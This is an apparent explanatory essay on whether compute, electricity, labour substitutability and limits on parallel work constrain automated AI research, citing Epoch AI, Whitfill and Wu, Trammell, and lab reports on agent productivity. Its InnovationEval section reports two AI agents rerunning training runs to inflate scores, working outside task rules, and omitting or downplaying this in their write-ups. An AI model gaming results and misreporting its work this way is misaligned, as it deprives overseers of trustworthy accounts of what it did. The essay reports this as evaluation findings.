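Even very large searches use little of the world's computing capacity. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search together wrote about 410,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 with short contexts can produce roughly that many. With 128,000-token contexts, the search would need about 40 racks, less than 0.1% of the 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. OpenAI's model is probably larger than Kimi, so the true share may have been several times higher, but it was still small.

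A single project is therefore usually limited by its own budget and can grow a hundredfold with enough funding, but the industry as a whole can't. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10 times a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size is growing only 3.4 times. It expects a shortage, especially for long-context work, that would raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. The demand estimate is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing those tokens are. If the shortage comes, projects that need the newest models could face rising prices even as the cost of last year's level of ability keeps falling.

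*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) argues that the supply of fast memory chips determines how quickly hardware can be produced. Li and Bye estimate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could postpone this.

Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year. Better hardware therefore provided only about a third more computing per watt each year, and the rest of the growth required new electricity supplies. Epoch AI also estimates that a data centre with the computing capacity of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips already needs about 1.1 gigawatts.

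The leading developers fall between these two cases. OpenAI's computing power grew faster in 2025 than the world's total, which tripled. Epoch AI also estimates that compute spending is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. For a search inside one of these companies, the company's own trend is a better guide than the industry's over the next year or so. Over longer periods the two growth rates have to converge, because no company can use more chips than exist.

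### How the limit moves in different fields

The disagreement about prices matters far more in some fields than in others. The table repeats the two-year projection for different starting shares, again holding the budget and evaluation costs fixed. The example tasks are only a rough guide to where a search might start.

| Evaluation's share today | Example | Increase at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate | Increase at Roodman's rate |
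|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Checking short proofs | 4.2 times | 63 times |
| 20% | Quick software tests | 2.6 times | 4.9 times |
| 50% | Training small models | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | Laboratory work | 1.08 times | 1.11 times |

A forecaster working on proofs needs a good estimate of future token prices. In forecasts of laboratory work, the assumed price trend makes almost no difference, so it is more useful to find out whether the laboratory can run more experiments at once.

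The next table shows which limits are likely to slow each field, and in what order. These are judgements based on the experiments and projects described so far.

| Field | Limit now | Likely next limit | Observation that would show the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Model strength and the cost of proposals | Lean capacity for large teams, or people's time to check formal statements | Proofs wait in a queue for Lean, or accepted ones wait for a reader |
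| Software | The model or the processors, depending on the set-up | Room for test environments, then tests that are faithful enough | Extra test machines add more evaluations than a faster model does; later, more candidates pass the tests but fail review |
| Model training | GPU time for evaluations, or model strength in small competitions | Model strength, if cheap small-scale tests predict large-scale results | A new model raises the score more than twice as many GPUs do |
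| Laboratory work | Time and cost per experiment | Model strength, if robots or simulations make experiments plentiful | More experiments a month stop producing more good results |

A team can spot most of these changes by recording each candidate's proposal cost, evaluation cost and waiting time. In the example with a 20% starting share, evaluation could come to cost more than proposals in less than seven months at Roodman's rate, so a yearly review might miss the change. It makes sense to measure again whenever the project adopts a new model, since one switch can change the price, the tokens per attempt and the context length at once.

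## Applying the method to AI research

In AI research, the result of one search can improve the inputs to the next, whereas a better circle packing doesn't make the model better at packing circles. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, which found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. A 1% gain changes little, but if larger gains arrive quickly and each one helps to find the next, a forecast that projects every input separately will underestimate the pace of progress.

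Some parts of AI research pass far more of the five tests for search than others. Work on faster code and small training runs passes most of them. A routine that gives the same output in less time is usually just as useful in a large training run as in a small one.

The expensive part is testing whether a change that helps a small model also helps a large one. Many such changes stop helping as models grow, and some do harm. Developers repeat promising experiments at several sizes and extrapolate the trend to larger ones, but the only complete test is a full-size training run, which can take months. Some questions can't be studied at small scale. For example, developers can't test a new way of training reasoning on a model too weak to reason.

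The number of useful experiments depends on how small an informative one can be. Whitfill and Wu write it as

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x is 1,000 if results carry over reliably from experiments a thousandth of full size. They use a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. At that ratio, a company could afford 333 experiments at a thousandth of full size, but only about three at a tenth.

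### Feedback and diminishing returns

Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that AI research could keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, which then find still better algorithms. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. In this simple model, progress accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency, that is, cuts the computing a model needs for a given performance by more than half.

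Eth and Davidson judge which force is stronger by comparing the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. The computing needed to train image-recognition systems halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For the video game Dota, the halving time was 25 days, though over a much shorter period. For language models, it was about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14. The cost of running language models halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a halving time of about six months for both training and running, and conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort.

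A modest difference in the returns would greatly change the pace. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, five doublings take about 20 months when each later one takes 20% less time than the last, and about 45 months when each takes 20% longer.

Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. They reply that efficiency gains also let experiments and training runs use less compute, as they have in the past.

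Whether that reply works depends on how a company uses its efficiency gains. If it keeps aiming for the same performance, each gain lets it run more experiments close to full size, but if it builds a stronger model, the experiments have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms leave E unchanged because they make experiments and full training runs more efficient in the same proportion. A company could choose a smaller training run to make room for more experiments, but it would give up some of the benefits of scale.

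### How far labour can replace compute

Both sides often state their case with a formula from economics that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, it is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour by people and AI systems, and Y is the pace of progress, with all three set to 1 today. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are interchangeable, and at ρ = 0 the formula becomes √(KL). When ρ is negative, the scarcer input caps the pace of progress. Economists often quote the elasticity σ = 1/(1 − ρ) instead, which is above 1 when the inputs are substitutes and below 1 when they are complements.

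Suppose compute stays fixed while labour grows a thousandfold, and ρ is −0.2. Then L^ρ is 1,000^(−0.2), or 0.251. Averaging that with 1 gives 0.626, and raising this to the power −5 gives about 10. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | No ceiling |
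| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The pace differs between the top and bottom rows by a factor of only 2.5 with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 165 with a thousand times the labour. An early speed-up is therefore weak evidence of where the acceleration would end.

Davidson's follow-up, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, quotes Epoch AI's argument that if experiments and insight are complements, AI researchers can speed up progress only until they run short of compute. Epoch AI expected some complementarity because it is common elsewhere in the economy, but admitted that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter that we know about". At ρ = −0.2, Davidson's article puts the ceiling at about 30 times today's pace, which matches the table. At that ceiling, a year of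 progress at today's rate would take about 12 days, so progress could still be fast under a compute limit.

The ceiling also depends on the weights. At ρ = −0.2, it is 8 if compute has two-thirds of the weight and 243 if compute has one-third.

The past growth of research compute is an argument against a clearly negative ρ. Research compute has grown perhaps ten-million-fold since 2012, far faster than the number of researchers. If the formula held with a clearly negative ρ, the shortage of researchers would have made extra chips nearly useless long ago. Those who think compute limits progress reply that the formula should count experiments near full size rather than raw compute. The number of such experiments may hardly have grown, because the largest models grew too.

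### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in both ways, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Not every company existed throughout, so there are only 27 yearly observations. They reason that if compute can easily replace researchers, companies will use much more of it per employee as it gets cheaper relative to wages. The version based on raw compute is

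ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The estimate is σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. The top row of the table above uses this value.

The other version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which adds training compute to the equation. It gives an elasticity of σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, a thousand times as many researchers would achieve no more than today's researchers do unless they could also run more experiments.

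The two versions give different results because they use prices that moved in opposite directions. In one, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as buyers do when one input can replace another. In the other, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on the input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

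Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, and they warn that this assumption could be badly wrong. The assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second estimate depends on how the number of employees changed. The employee counts include operations and product staff, and some wage figures come from job advertisements.

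The elasticity also determines what it would take for progress to keep accelerating. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ A^φ Y^λ

The constant θ sets the overall speed. φ is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when more research runs in parallel. The number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can run grows with A. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires φ + λ > 1. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires φ > 1. In that case, even a fixed human workforce would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

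In the boundary case, σ = 1, acceleration requires φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute. If γ is two-thirds, labour's contribution counts for only a third as much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that this adjustment cuts the estimated returns to research to about a third, which is below the level needed for acceleration. Eth and Davidson could therefore be right that software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, but wrong about what happens when only the number of researchers grows. One experiment the article proposes, giving research projects randomly chosen compute budgets, could provide better evidence.

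### How many researchers can work at once

More compute might not be enough either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that research can use only so many parallel workers at any given time. Two teams that write the same paper produce only one useful paper, whereas adding a second identical factory doubles the output of goods. In Trammell's example of a robot factory, no number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in several rounds.

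Standard growth models allow extra researchers to become less productive, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell adds a limit:

effective research input = min(raw research input, parallelization technology)

Parallelization technology means the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Examples include software that runs teams of agents and a simulator that lets engineers test many factory changes at once.

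Trammell gives two reasons for the limit in AI research. Extra chips can't shorten an experiment whose steps have to run one after another. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, which may be hard for copies of one model because they have the same biases. In Trammell's example, one Einstein working with one Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein.

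AI researchers also have advantages over people because new copies can start with the same context and immediately share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects these advantages to allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together, but not to remove the limit. Further increases depend on how quickly parallelization technology improves.

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Effect of automating AI research |
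|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The standard models' prediction holds, including an explosion if they predict one |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than technology in general | An explosion still occurs, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Suppose a company runs 1,000 automated researchers and has the tools to use up to 10,000 productively. If the number of researchers grows tenfold a year and the number it can use only doubles, the company reaches the limit after about 17 months. After two years, it has 100,000 researchers but can use only 40,000. More chips for experiments wouldn't let it use any of the other 60,000 unless they raised that limit.

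AIRA2's small gain from a second set of four GPUs is consistent with such a limit, but it came from one system and doesn't show how the limit moves as tools improve. Trammell proposes measuring this by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model with public code, train more efficiently. Researchers would compare progress over a fixed period to find the point where additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Then they would measure how much that point shifts with better coordination tools. The fixed period helps separate the limits of parallel work from the tendency of improvements to get harder over time.

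Such an experiment should also give every agent the same amount of compute, whatever the size of its group. If each group got the same total instead, larger groups could fail to do better because they were short of compute rather than because they coordinated poorly, which would mix up the two disputes again.

### An attempt to rediscover a published method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can carry out a whole machine-learning project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. At the earlier price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $7,500 per agent. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had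 seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But the method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from work outside the task's rules. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye lowered the estimate to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

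Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. They reran almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, in effect exploiting the optimizer's curse on purpose. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Anyone using such agents would have to check every claim, which would add to the work of an evaluation.

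Newer models that probably knew the SDPO paper from their training data still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest, using a partial reconstruction of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several poor results. A lack of ideas therefore doesn't fully explain the agents' difficulty. Model strength seems to be the limiting factor here, but we would need a run with a much larger compute budget to rule out a shortage of experiments.

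This first version uses only one human paper, and people chose it knowing that its method worked. The comparison leaves out the paper's authors' failed projects, so matching the paper is a higher standard than matching a typical project. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Delegated work at OpenAI and Anthropic

Company figures cover the smaller tasks that researchers hand to agents every day. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed, so part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

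Success also varies with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents succeeded on 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

How much these rates speed up research also depends on the time spent checking attempts and redoing failures. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch. With a 23% success rate, delegating takes 2.8 hours on average, hardly less than doing the work by hand. With a 46% success rate, it takes 2.1 hours, which makes the researcher about 1.4 times as fast. The benefit is larger if the researcher can do something else while the agent works.

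In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in mid-August. The Rundown AI gives 5.7 agent workdays per researcher for October. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's available compute had also grown, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and says that compute may become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink.

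People still choose most research directions. Planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in OpenAI's September report, and researchers interviewed for the November figures criticised the agents' judgement. That may be changing, since the same researchers credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with helping to produce key ideas for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra.

METR made the most direct estimate of overall acceleration by examining Anthropic's internal data. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR also concluded that it had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

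Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not a controlled experiment. The assessment states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own index suggests that the gain extends beyond the tasks Claude leads. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, weighted by human working time. If that work had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research and development as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.9 times, Claude would also have to speed up much of the work that people lead, or other inputs would have to contribute. The comparison is rough because the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

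Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A twofold speed-up can't settle whether it will compound, because the elasticity formula allows such a speed-up with or without a ceiling on the pace. With fixed compute and equal weights, doubling the pace takes 4 times the labour at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, and about 4.5 times at ρ = −0.2, where there is one. The twofold speed-up counts somewhat against ρ = −1, where even unlimited labour would only just double the pace, but Anthropic's compute was also growing, which weakens that inference.

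### What a six-week delay costs

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of its length.

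For the effect to be that small, most of the work that leads to dangerous capabilities has to continue during the pause. Amodei's announcement allows smaller-scale research to continue, and OpenAI's September report shows that a company can quickly move its chips to other work. In August, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models. Within a week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

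A simple calculation shows how six weeks could shrink to a few days. If D is the length of the delay, s is the share of progress that depends on the delayed run, and m is the share of that progress the company makes up by other means, then

time lost = D × s × (1 − m)

With D = 42 days, s = 0.4 and m = 0.85, the loss is about 2.5 days. These values are illustrative, not the forecasters' assumptions. The 85% describes computing at OpenAI, not research progress at Anthropic, and chips moved to second-choice projects probably produce less than they would on first-choice ones.

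The answer therefore depends on the same dispute about compute. If small experiments can provide most of the information a full-size run would, a loss of a few days is plausible. If they can provide none of it, the same calculation gives a loss of about 17 days with s = 0.4, or the full six weeks if all progress depends on the delayed run.
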